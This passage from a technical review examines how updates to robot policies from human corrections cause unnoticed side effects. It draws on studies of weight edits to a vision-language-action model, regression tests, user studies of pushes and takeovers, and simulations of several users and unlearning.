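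The two averages also come from different starts. The first covers the 106 starts on which the new policy succeeded and the second covers the 27 on which the old one did, with only 25 in common. Comparing such averages can be misleading. In the eyeglasses task, successful attempts became *longer*, rising from an average of 158 steps to 224. Both policies succeeded on 13 starts, and the new one also succeeded on 31 where the old one had failed. If the robot still took 158 steps on each of the 13 and about 252 on each of the 31, the average would rise to 224 without the robot slowing down on any start where it used to succeed. The edit may instead have made the robot more persistent, so that it holds on and keeps trying, as Abbas and Seraj suggest, and the averages fit both explanations.

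A better test would compare times only for starts from which both policies succeed, and divide each attempt into stages. The reach for the cube comes before the fault, so a faster reach would be a side effect. Time saved between the first grasp and the bowl would mostly come from the repair. This test would leave few pairs and exclude the harder starts, but the times would at least be comparable.

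### The same repair in another part of the network

In π0.5, a vision-language model reads the camera images and the instruction. The action expert turns the result into movements, and its final layer, the action head, outputs the commands for the joints and the gripper. Abbas and Seraj built the same repair into each of these places and tested every version on 64 new starts. The old policy succeeded from five of them.

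| Where the edit was made | Recorded drops left, of 21 | Successes, of 64 | Fixed | Broken | Gripper closes in first chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 5 | – | – | 2% |
| Vision-language model | 0 | 55 | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Action expert | 1 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 52% |
| Action head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 94% |
| Action head, with a gate | 0 | 30 | 28 | 3 | 9% |

The second column covers only the requested change. The researchers replayed 21 recorded moments at which the old policy let go of the cube, and counted how often the edited policy still did. The plain action-head edit removed 19 of the 21 drops. In actual runs, however, it fixed none of the old policy's failures and lost all five of its successes. In 94% of episodes the gripper closed within the first chunk of 15 steps, before the arm had reached anything to pick up.

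Replaying some unrelated decisions revealed the problem without any new runs. The researchers had seven recordings of the robot approaching the banana with an open gripper, and the action-head edit closed the gripper in six of them.

The action head is a simple linear layer, so the edit spread just as the correction did in the speed example. It shifted the gripper command by 1.09 when the robot was about to drop the cube and by 1.10 when it was approaching the banana. The layer's inputs in these two situations are apparently too similar for a minimal edit to separate them. The gated version, which another AI editor built independently, also used examples of decisions that should stay the same. It shifted the command by 1.46 before the cube drop but by only 0.15 on the approach to the banana.

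An edit to the vision-language model changes how the network processes the instruction and leaves the later layers unchanged. Those layers could already control when to hold and when to let go, given the right representation of the instruction. The edit was small, with a median change of 1.7% of a layer's weights, measured by their norm. The median for the action expert was 99%, because a built-in scaling factor suppresses much of its layers' output and the edit had to compensate.

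Abbas and Seraj conclude that a repair belongs where the working input and the failing input differ. They compared locations for only one task and one wording, so the rule is plausible but not established. It is worrying for takeover corrections because training on recorded actions may just make the robot close its gripper more often, without changing how it interprets the situation.

### How much harm a clean result allows

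Finding no broken episodes doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an update breaks a share q of the old successes, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 17% for 16 trials and 4.6% for 64. The edited policy in the study still scored 16 out of 16 on putting a banana on a plate, which is compatible with a break rate of 17%. At that rate, a home robot that did the task daily would fail about once every six days.

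The n in this formula counts only trials in which the old policy succeeded. The best edit in the location test fixed 50 starts and broke none, but the old policy had succeeded from only five starts, so the upper bound is 45%. In the larger test, 2 of 27 old successes broke, and the bound is about 22%. Testing a repair on a task that the robot usually failed therefore reveals little about how often the repair breaks old successes, even if the evidence that it helps is overwhelming.

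Measuring more things makes false alarms more likely. If someone tests ten independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is usually lower when measures are related, as speed and time to finish are. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5%. Abbas and Seraj used a refinement of this when they gave seven AI editors one faulty task each. The only convincing result had p = 0.004, which became 0.026 after they allowed for the other six.

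A stricter threshold also misses more real side effects. When a missed harm is worse than a false alarm, it seems better to keep the loose threshold at first, then retest whatever it flags with new seeds and another run of the old policy. In the butter task, rerunning the old policy was enough to show that the apparent loss might be noise.

One of the AI editors also tried to stop the arm from closing its empty gripper above a stack of blocks. Across 32 starts, these useless closures fell from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 16 to 17.

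### An edit confined to 65 rows

Testing can only cover a sample of situations, but some edits come with a guarantee for the untested ones. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) worked with a version of π0.5 that handled familiar instructions well but often misunderstood paraphrases. For example, when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

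A VLA reads an instruction as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a row of numbers, called an embedding, in a large table. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, found rows that led to the wrong behaviour and moved them toward the rows of familiar words such as "stove" and "bowl":

new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × average of the target rows.

The strength α was between 0.5 and 1. The best edit changed 65 of 257,152 rows and nothing else in the network. On 765 paraphrases that were not used to make the edit, the number of successful episodes rose from 660 to 704. Of the episodes that had failed before the edit, 48 now succeeded, and 4 that had succeeded now failed.

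If an instruction contains none of the edited tokens, the network never uses the edited rows, so given the same images and random noise, it must output exactly the same action as before. This follows from how the network works, so it also holds for untested instructions. In the experiment, no outcomes changed for the 430 instructions without an edited token. All 52 changes occurred among the other 335.

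The guarantee applies to identical inputs, but two runs of a simulator don't always produce identical inputs. Zhang and colleagues found images that differed by one brightness level in up to 16 values. With two smaller edits from the same study, one episode switched from failure to success even though its instruction contained no edited token. They attribute this to the simulator, not the edit.

It also does not cover instructions that *do* contain an edited token. An edited row affects every instruction with that token, including those in which the old meaning was right. All four broken episodes had such instructions. One was "position both italian espresso makers on the cooking surface", which the robot had previously carried out. The researchers did not determine which row caused the failure.

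These instructions still need to be tested, and with large samples. In an earlier test on 200 paraphrases, the same edit fixed 6 episodes and broke 2 (p = 0.29), so the improvement could not be distinguished from chance. A smaller edit, which changed 20 rows, fixed 14 episodes and broke none with one simulator seed, but fixed 2 and broke 4 with another.

Zhang and colleagues also used action distance, in this case to check that the repair worked as intended. For seven paraphrases, they measured how far the robot's actions were from its actions under a familiar wording. The 20-row edit reduced the median distance to 37% of its original value. Changing only the length of the rows, not their direction, left it at 100%. But action distance can't replace full runs. For one instruction, a weaker version of the edit brought the actions even closer, yet it wasn't the best version in full runs.

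The guarantee applies only when the fault lies in how the robot reads particular words. In 13 further sessions, the editor worked on other problems, such as unfamiliar camera positions and recovery from failed grasps. In 12 of them it withdrew its edit or submitted none, and in the other it kept an edit that brought no significant improvement. The owner of the shelf robot would have the same difficulty, because her complaint is about speed in a certain place, not about any word in her instructions.

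### Refusing updates that break something

A developer can also make the test part of the update, so that a new version replaces the old one only if it passes. Software engineers call this a regression test. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a policy made of explicit rules instead of network weights. In one example, a simulated household robot tries to put an object into a closed cabinet. A language model analyzes the failure and generates a rule that the robot should open its destination if it has arrived there holding the object and the destination is closed.

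An ordinary program then tests the new set of rules. It accepts the change only if

- success on the targeted cases rises, or stays the same while another measure chosen in advance improves, such as the number of invalid actions, and
- success on a protected set of other cases does not fall.

Otherwise it restores the old rules. In a text-based household simulation, three rounds of edits solved groups of 41, 18 and 75 tasks that the robot had previously failed completely. None of the groups solved earlier got worse.

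Cao and colleagues prove that an accepted edit can't lower success on the protected set, which follows from the acceptance rule. They note that this holds only for the finite set of cases tested. Even within that set, the acceptance rule compares only success rates, so an edit that breaks one case and fixes another can pass, unless the old rules already solved every case. An edit that doubled the length of every protected trip would pass too, because the acceptance rule protects only success. The robot's rules mostly don't control grip or path, since the system relies on ready-made motor skills to carry out each action.

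When results are noisy, a test that allows no losses would reject many harmless updates. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows small losses. Its system improves a robot's skill programs and written instructions without changing any model weights. It tries each revision on 22 tasks, with five fixed starts per task. A revision passes if average success rises and no task loses more than one success. The system then combines the revisions that passed and tests the combination, because changes that are harmless separately can conflict.

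Five attempts are too few to catch moderate damage reliably. A task passes if at least four of the five attempts succeed. If a task that always worked now works 80% of the time, it still passes about 74% of the time (0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2). At a 60% success rate, it passes about a third of the time. Each comparison also uses the latest version as its baseline, so small losses could add up over repeated updates.

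| Study | What the update changes | What it can promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and Seraj | 13% of the network's stored values | Nothing in advance, only test results for 16 tasks | Everything untested, and smaller losses on tested tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 65 embedding rows | Identical actions for identical inputs without an edited token | Instructions that contain an edited token |
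| Cao and colleagues | Explicit rules | No lower success rate on the protected cases | Other cases, and how the robot moves |
| Wang and colleagues | Skill programs and written instructions | At most one loss in five test runs of any task | Small losses, and other tasks |

An ordinary update from human corrections is most like the first row, since it usually changes shared weights. A developer could add a regression test to check that speed and clearance, among other measures, haven't worsened. This would catch the shelf robot's slow crossing of the living room if the test included that room, without relying on the owner to notice it.

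## Studies with people: what they teach by accident and what they notice afterwards

A simulator can run the old and new policies from hundreds of matched starting points, but it can't supply a person's corrections. In a home, the same person gives the feedback and judges the result. She may teach the robot things she didn't intend, and afterwards she may not notice what else has changed. Researchers have studied these two problems separately, mostly with simple tasks and often with few participants.

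### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues compared two ways of learning from a push that lowers a cup but also tilts it by accident. The robot can update all the reward weights or only the weight of the feature that changed most.

The one-feature rule assumes that a person wants to change a single aspect of the motion at any given moment. It uses J(i), the effect of weight i on the features of the best path, and ΔΦ, the difference in features between the corrected path and the planned one. Someone who wants to change only feature i should push in a way that makes ΔΦ point along J(i), so the rule models the probability of the observed change as

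P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp |J(i) · ΔΦ|

and picks the feature for which this is highest. Because the researchers assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, the product is simply the change in feature i, and the rule picks the largest change. This requires comparable scales, so they normalise the features first. The robot chooses again at every time step, which means that one long push can still teach it several features in turn.

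An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff in the one-feature rule. The first push raises closeness to the table by 0.5 and tilt by 0.2. The second, made when the arm is already lower, raises closeness by 0.25 and tilt by 0.3. With a step size of 1 and weights starting at zero, the all-weights update ends with weights of 0.75 for closeness and 0.5 for tilt. The one-feature rule updates only closeness after the first push and only tilt after the second, so it ends at 0.5 and 0.3. It learns less of the accidental tilt, but also less about closeness to the table, because it ignores the change in closeness from the second push.

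In simulation, the user whose noisy pushes pulled the arm too close had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps with the one-feature rule and 5.24 when the robot updated all the weights. The two rules performed the same with a simulated user who pushed perfectly.

### What twelve people taught a robot arm

Losey and colleagues then asked 12 people to correct a real seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The arm's reward had three features: the length of the path, the distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task, the arm's only error was carrying the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Every participant did both tasks with both rules. The table of results shows which rule did better.

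| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | One-feature |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-feature | One-feature |
| Height on the final learned path | All-weights | One-feature |
| Updates in the wrong direction | One-feature had fewer | One-feature had fewer |
| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

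When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the cup angle, which had been right from the start, but the robot learned the height less well. The example with two pushes shows the same pattern, probably for the same reason, though the researchers don't establish this. When both features were wrong, the one-feature rule improved the result for both. The researchers suggest that the rule helps more when the teaching task is more complex.

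Participants also noticed the difference. They rated the one-feature robot as better at learning what they meant and less likely to learn something wrong that they had to undo. One survey statement about undoing was that they had to re-teach something the robot "started off knowing well", which is a regression in the sense used here. But they didn't feel significantly more successful with either rule, and the robot's motions during the task were about equally good overall.

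Comparing each person with themselves makes a small sample more informative, and the difference in wrong-direction updates was consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that people teach a robot things by accident and that the update rule affects how much. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a home, because all the participants came from one university community, 11 of the 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the path they were supposed to teach. The researchers also told participants which features the robot knew and which rule it was using. Some people may have adapted by correcting one thing at a time, in which case part of the benefit came from the explanation rather than the rule. The study found no difference in time or force, but with only 12 participants it could easily have missed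 a moderate one.

The method works out what a person wants from the shape of the path. Losey and colleagues say that preferences about timing would need a different approach, and this gap matters for the shelf robot.

### Pushes that only make sense together

People sometimes deliberately make a change they don't want as a step toward a better result. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that learns from each push separately infers from the first one that she doesn't mind a squeezed or stretched bag.

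Updating one feature at a time would not reliably prevent this, because the bag's shape might be the feature that changed most. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K pushes under each reward the person might have in mind:

D = Σₜ d^(K−t) · R(path after push t) − c · Σₜ ‖push t‖².

R is the candidate reward, d is a discount that gives older pushes less weight, and c sets how heavily effort is penalized. The program then compares D with D*, the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same reward. The likelihood of the person's pushes is approximately exp(D − D*).

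Because of this comparison, the robot doesn't treat the first push as evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's pushes score −1.0 under a reward that protects the bag. The best possible score is −0.8, since moving one arm always distorts the bag for a moment, so the likelihood of the pushes is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. Under a reward that ignores the bag, the effort of restoring its shape was wasted, so the pushes score −0.5 when 0 was possible. Their likelihood is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, so the robot correctly favours the reward that protects the bag.

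Nine people tried the task with real robot arms, five times each. The program had to identify the right reward among three candidates, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. It was right in 82.2% of cases when it considered the sequence of corrective pushes, in 53.3% when it considered only the final path, and in 31.1% when it treated each push separately. In that last condition, the correct reward sometimes started out as the most likely but lost its lead as more pushes arrived.

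The researchers designed this task so that the pushes would depend on one another. In a browser experiment where 15 people steered a single robot, learning from only the final path worked about as well as learning from the sequence of pushes. Choosing among three ready-made rewards is also much easier than learning weights from scratch. Still, the problem probably extends beyond grocery bags. When the owner of the shelf robot corrects its speed at the shelf on Monday and in the living room on Tuesday, she is giving two halves of one instruction, and a robot that learns from each separately may undo part of what it learned from the first. The method covers pushes within a single task. To handle corrections made days apart, the robot would have to keep the earlier ones and interpret them together with the later ones.

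### When no known feature explains a push

These methods assume that the robot's list of features includes what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers what should happen when it doesn't. In the main example, a person pushes a cup closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table.

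They model a person's push as

P(push | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the push under θ),

where θ holds the weights the person might have in mind and β describes how closely people's actions follow those weights. A very large β describes a person who always chooses the cheapest push, and β = 0 describes one who pushes at random. Most earlier methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, and call it the robot's *situational confidence*.

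A small example shows why a fixed β can cause trouble. Suppose the robot considers two explanations for any push, that the person wants to protect the laptop or that they want a shorter path. There are ten possible pushes. Under each explanation, one push has a penalty of 0 and the others have penalties of 2 or more. The person pushes the cup down, which neither explanation fits well, since the penalty is 2 under the laptop explanation and 3 under the other. With β fixed at 5, the laptop explanation comes out about 148 times more likely (e⁵), and the robot becomes almost certain of it even though it is false. If the robot can also consider β = 0, the push has a probability of 0.1, compared with about 0.00005 under the best explanation with β = 5, so the robot treats the push as unexplained.

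At β = 0, the push gives no information about θ, so the robot keeps its old weights. At low values of β, it learns a little, much as if it had reduced its learning rate for that push. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could discard such a push and carry on, while a robot that shares a task with a person could stop and ask what they meant. Asking seems better for the owner of a home robot, because discarding the push prevents accidental learning but leaves her complaint unresolved, and she will probably push again.

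In tests, a robot arm still learned the right weights from a person's slightly clumsy demonstration of staying near the table, though with somewhat lower confidence. Another demonstration, this one simulated, kept the cup away from the person's body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. It assigned almost equal probability to all the weights, at the lowest confidence. So the method can distinguish an imprecise teacher from a missing feature, at least in clear cases like these.

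The method fails when a wrong explanation fits the correction well. If the shelf robot has a feature for overall speed but none for the shelf, a preference for low speed explains the owner's correction, so the robot would slow down everywhere with high confidence. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to become more common as the robot's set of possible explanations grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong one that fits. Only more varied feedback would then reveal the mistake. The method also doesn't help with a cup that tilts by accident if tilt is already one of the robot's features.

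### When people step in

A robot whose training treats silence as approval also learns when nobody corrects it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how reliable silence is as a sign of approval. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm whenever they liked. The researchers told them that the robot was learning and that more successes would earn them more money. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full amount. Without help, the plan would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

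| | Good robot (75%) | Poor robot (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a good robot and let it continue. They now suggest that people expect more of a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with a poor one. Although the poor robot needed three times as many corrections, people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as an explanation. The finding also fits MacGlashan and colleagues' study, in which online workers' ratings of a virtual dog depended on how the dog had behaved before.

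These rates imply that about 1% of the attempts people left alone would have been failures with the good robot, compared with about 26% with the poor robot. The difference arises because the poor robot gave people more failures to miss and fewer successes to leave alone. Wang and colleagues report 7.1% for the good robot and 4.1% for the poor one, and advise against treating silence as approval when the robot is good. Their figures are hard to reconcile with their miss rates, which suggest that silence is less trustworthy when the robot is poor.

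People also corrected the poor robot later. When its motion was direct, they stepped in with 5% of the path left, compared with 14% for the good robot. A recording of a poor robot therefore contains a long stretch of bad motion before each takeover. This matters for systems that also train on the robot's actions before a takeover. Wang and colleagues recommend giving those actions less weight than the correction.

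Frequent corrections of a good robot cause a milder problem. Someone who grabs the arm unnecessarily still guides it to the right hole, so the recorded data isn't wrong. But each correction can trigger another update, which can have side effects. With a better robot, a larger share of these updates respond to faults that didn't exist.

The researchers didn't test whether people would correct subtler regressions, such as a robot reaching the right hole more slowly or with a firmer grip. In this study, failure meant that a shape would end up in the wrong place, in full view of someone who had no other task.

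*Q-OIL* (2026), by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, suggests that people often let such changes pass. Eight people with experience of remote robot control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers had separately trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge how far the arm was from success at each moment. People usually took over after the arm had stalled or lost ground over several steps. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same at those moments as when they didn't take over.

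If people mainly respond to stalled progress, a side effect that doesn't interrupt the task will rarely prompt a takeover. The robot that crosses the living room at half speed, for example, is still making progress. But progress is far from a complete explanation. On held-out data, a model based on it flagged 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model based on the quality of single actions did worse, with 45% and 11%.

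### What a takeover contains

Many training methods treat the person's actions during a takeover as the right ones to copy. To check this, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared each action with what the reference policy would have done in the same situation. Their score is

n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where n is the estimated number of steps to the goal, a is the action taken and a* is the reference policy's choice. A score of 1 is as good as the reference. Full demonstrations by people averaged 1.91, but actions during takeovers averaged 3.16.

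They also measured whole takeovers, scoring the arm's distance from its goal by the number of steps it still needed to succeed. In 83.0% of takeovers, the arm approached its goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1% it ended farther away than it began. Necessary retreats don't explain these cases, because backing out of a bad grasp should reduce the number of steps remaining. The human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

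These figures probably exaggerate how bad the takeovers were. People steered with a hand controller that could move the gripper but not turn it. The estimates also come from a network trained for one way of doing each task, so they may undervalue a different one, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy has learned to approach it from the right. But even a good alternative can cause side effects when a robot learns to copy it, because the policy then has to combine two strategies that may be incompatible.

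The researchers therefore treat a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control. A naive version of this would also raise the value of the robot's actions just before the takeover, because the value of each step includes the discounted value of the next one. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the last action before the person stepped in gains 0.45, and the one before it gains about 0.4. Those actions made the person step in, so training would reward the robot for mistakes that lead to a takeover.

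To prevent this, they train two value networks, one that includes the bonus and guides the policy, and one that omits the bonus and supplies the estimates of future value for both. This keeps the bonus from reaching earlier steps. When they used a single network instead, success fell as they increased the bonus. With four people supervising two simulated tasks, the full method outperformed the alternatives and needed fewer interventions.

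### Judging whether an update helped

People who work with a learning robot notice that it changes, but they can't necessarily predict how. In an earlier experiment with ten people, Losey and colleagues compared an arm that learned from pushes with one that yielded and then returned to its original path. Participants found the learning arm more understanding and easier to work with, but not significantly more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode", as one would expect if the weights changed gradually and the planner then switched to a different route.

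Solomon and colleagues tested directly whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Each participant trained an agent in a simple computer game, where it crossed a grid towards a goal, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The scoring was public: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for every step.

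In each of the five rounds, the participant watched the agent play one board (a layout of the grid), then reviewed its moves and replaced any they disagreed with. A program then chose the new policy from a set of ready-made ones by finding the one that agreed with the most corrections so far. The next step depended on the participant's group.

| Group | People | After each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had been updated |
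| Same board | 62 | Old and new policies side by side on the corrected board |
| Random board | 76 | Old and new policies side by side on a randomly chosen board |
| Revealing board | 73 | Old and new policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most |

The last three groups could accept or refuse each update. In the notice-only group, the game adopted every update automatically, so its results show the effect of unfiltered updates. The new policy was better on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, but better on average across 18 boards in only 65%. So at least 9% of the updates improved the corrected board without improving the average.

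The researchers counted a choice as correct if the participant picked the policy with the higher average score across all 18 boards. For updates that did not raise this average, people who had watched the corrected board chose correctly in 42.0% of cases, compared with 72.7% for those who had watched the revealing board. Random guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time. So people who had watched the corrected board accepted most of these updates, even though the researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse.

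Better choices also led to better agents. After five rounds, agents in the revealing-board group scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. The revealing-board group was the only one in which participants who trusted their agent had significantly better agents than those who didn't. This group also trusted its agents most often, but the difference was clear only against the random-board group.

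### Why replaying the corrected situation hides spillover

Replaying the corrected situation is a good way to check whether an update improved the agent in that situation. People in the same-board group were the best at judging this. They recognised real improvements on that board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the revealing-board group.

The board a person corrects is the least likely place to find harm. The program picks the new policy because it agrees with the corrections made on that board, so an improvement there is almost guaranteed. Much of the spillover happens in places the person wasn't correcting. Suppose an update raises the score by 2 points on the corrected board, lowers it by 6 on one other board and leaves the remaining 16 unchanged. The average falls by 0.22 points, but the replay of the corrected board shows a clear improvement, so someone who accepts the update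 has correctly judged what she saw.

The same would happen with the home robot. After the update, its owner would watch it pass the shelf, since that is where she had a complaint. She would see it pass slowly and be satisfied, but she would learn nothing about how it behaves in the living room. The risk of missing a side effect is greatest when the feedback has worked, because a convincing improvement gives her no reason to look elsewhere.

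Participants in Wang and colleagues' study missed only 2.8% of a good robot's failures, so people can be excellent at spotting failures that happen in front of them. Solomon and colleagues' result therefore seems to have less to do with inattention than with what people get to see.

### Choosing what to show

The revealing board works well when the harm is concentrated in one place. In the example above, the program would show the board with the loss of 6 points. It works less well when the harm is spread over many boards. If the update adds 2 points on the corrected board and subtracts 0.3 on each of the other 17, the average falls by 0.17, but the largest difference is still the gain on the corrected board. The program would then show the participant the same misleading success that a replay would. A robot that becomes slightly slower everywhere has this kind of side effect, which can only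 be detected by averaging over many situations.

Solomon and colleagues could find the revealing board because they had a public scoring rule and could run both policies on all 18 boards. A home robot has no such score, which is why someone has to ask the owner which version is better. The researchers build on earlier work that shows people where two policies differ most, and this doesn't require a score. For the shelf robot, a program could compare the old and new policies' commands on recorded trips and replay the largest differences. The largest would probably be at the shelf, where the policy was supposed to change, so the program should leave that situation out and show the largest difference that remains. The owner would then see the robot crawl across the living room and could decide whether she minds.

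The study was also limited because it involved no physical robot and participants could see the whole grid at once. More importantly, no policy learned from anyone's feedback. The program switched between policies that the researchers had trained in advance for different preferences, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava. Switching probably produces larger and more coherent changes than a short round of fine-tuning, which would make them easier to see. The 65% figure also depends on which policies were in the bank, so it can't be used to estimate how often real updates help. The comparison between the three groups that saw demonstrations is more reliable, because they all corrected the same kind of agent, could refuse an update, and differed only in what they saw before deciding.

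Asking people which display they prefer would not have revealed the problem. The groups reported similar overall satisfaction with the demonstrations, and the same-board group gave the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the two displays, so that people first see that the agent has adopted their correction and then where else its behaviour has changed.

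## Several teachers and many rounds: simulations with scripted users

The studies with people each involve one teacher at a time and at most a few updates. A robot in a shared home could go through dozens of updates, based on corrections from people who want different things. Pathak and Krishna simulated such a deployment with *scripted users*, which are programs that monitor the robot and correct it whenever its behavior conflicts with the preferences written into them.

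### Rerunning a deployment without one person

With scripted users, researchers can rerun the whole deployment without one user, keeping the same random numbers for everyone else's sessions. This produces the *counterfactual robot*, the one that would exist if that user had never been there. Comparing it with the actual robot shows what the user changed, including indirect changes, because each user corrects a robot that earlier users have already shaped. Researchers could not do this with real people, who would have to repeat weeks of corrections on a robot with a different history.

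Pathak and Krishna used two tasks. In Delivery2D, a robot seen from above picks up an object, carries it through a low or a high gap in a wall, and puts it down in a goal area. User A prefers a low gap and drop position, user B prefers a high gap and drop position, and user C wants the high gap, a middle drop position and slow movement. A fourth user, H, wants the object just outside the goal area, so a robot that does what H wants fails the task. In Arm3, an arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. Its users disagree about whether the elbow should point up or down, where on the shelf the object belongs, and how fast the joints may move. Here H wants the object off the shelf.

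The robot first learns from 200 demonstrations. The users then take turns, usually in the order ABCABC, with four sessions each. After each session, the policy trains on a mix of half new corrections, a quarter earlier corrections and a quarter original demonstrations.

One user's presence led the others to correct the robot for somewhat different reasons and in different places, though not more often. The difference in places disappeared when each user finished all four sessions before the next user started.

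### An arm that got worse at its task

The largest side effect was a loss of basic ability. The policy for Arm3 succeeded in 92% of attempts before any corrections and in 33% after sessions with A, B and H. The counterfactual robot, which only A and B had corrected, succeeded in 60%, so 32 of the 59 lost percentage points would have been lost without H.

This can't be due to incompetent teachers, because the scripted users succeed in 98 to 100% of attempts when they control the arm themselves. The original demonstrations made up a quarter of every batch, so old data gave only partial protection. Pathak and Krishna don't identify the cause. A network trained on both elbow positions might blend them into a motion that does neither properly. Their networks are small and receive a few position measurements instead of camera images, so a large model, which they didn't test, might keep the two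 positions separate.

### Whose wishes prevail

When users disagree, the order in which they train a robot can affect whose wishes it follows more closely. Suppose a robot's speed is a single number that starts at 0.3, and each session moves it halfway to the current user's wish. One user wants 0.1 and another wants 0.5. If the first user starts, the speed falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.35. If the second starts, it rises to 0.4 and then falls to 0.25. The difference remains after many rounds, with the speed at the end of each round settling at about 0.37 if the first user starts and 0.23 if the second does. Training on all the corrections mixed together would give 0.3.

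Pathak and Krishna found a similar pattern when they compared two ways of removing a user. *One-pass retraining* deletes the user's corrections, mixes the rest and trains once from the starting policy. *Replay* repeats the remaining sessions in their original order with the same random seeds.

The robot retrained in one pass matched the wishes of the first user in each round more often than the counterfactual robot did. In the order ABC, the share of test runs that matched A's wishes for route and drop position was 25 percentage points higher, and in the order CBA, the share that matched C's wishes was 19 points higher. Training in sequence must therefore have favoured the later users, as in the speed example, even though earlier sessions stayed in the buffer and contributed more to training overall. In one example, the first session accounted for 19% of all gradient updates and the last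 for 9%.

If one person in a household always corrects the robot last, the robot might therefore favor that person's wishes, even if everyone gives the same amount of feedback. Real people are less consistent than these scripted users, though. They may change their minds or give in to each other, which could weaken or reverse the effect.

With takeover corrections, replay removed a user's influence as well as random variation in training allows. The replayed robot's average action distance from the counterfactual robot was 0.91 times the noise floor on Delivery2D and 0.90 times on Arm3. On Delivery2D, one-pass retraining gave 1.30 times the noise floor, both in the original experiment and in a control where everyone corrected the original robot, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. The loss of order therefore explains the error on this task. On Arm3, the same control reduced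 the error by 26%, so some of the error there came from users influencing one another.

All these distances are small. Even the deployed robot, with the user's full influence, was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual robot. The conclusions depend on comparing methods on the same random seeds, usually 20, and a single pair of robots would show very little.

Training order also matters in other kinds of models. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) analyses a linear model and finds that the effect of similarity between two tasks depends on whether they are close together or far apart in the sequence. So knowing which teacher came last would not be enough to predict the result.

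Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on four data sets in sequence and varied only one data set's place in the order. They then tried to remove that data set's influence by *gradient ascent*, training the model to fit it worse. In the two largest models, the resulting change in accuracy on maths problems differed by 20 percentage points or more between training orders.

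Their theory for linear models explains how a small initial difference can grow. If Δ₀ is the difference between the weights of two models trained in different orders, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the step size and the data to be removed. If each step stretches the difference by 10% in some direction, it is almost seven times as large after 20 steps. A method that uses only the data to be removed and ignores the training history can't bring both models to the same target.

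Pathak and Krishna tried a version of gradient ascent that also kept fitting the other users' corrections. On Arm3, it lowered success from 76% to 54% and left the robot ten noise floors from the target. They also tried giving each user a separate add-on network that an operator could delete. Deleting one lowered success to 2%, because each was trained with the others active and worked only in combination with them.

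### Partial corrections pass on earlier teaching

Replay works much less well if users only nudge the robot, because each recorded action is then partly the robot's own. With a correction strength α of 0.3, the robot supplies 70% of it. In Delivery2D, suppose A has taught the robot to move down toward the low gap at 0.04 per step, and B wants it to move up at 0.04. With upward movement as positive, B's nudge produces

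0.7 × (−0.04) + 0.3 × 0.04 = −0.016.

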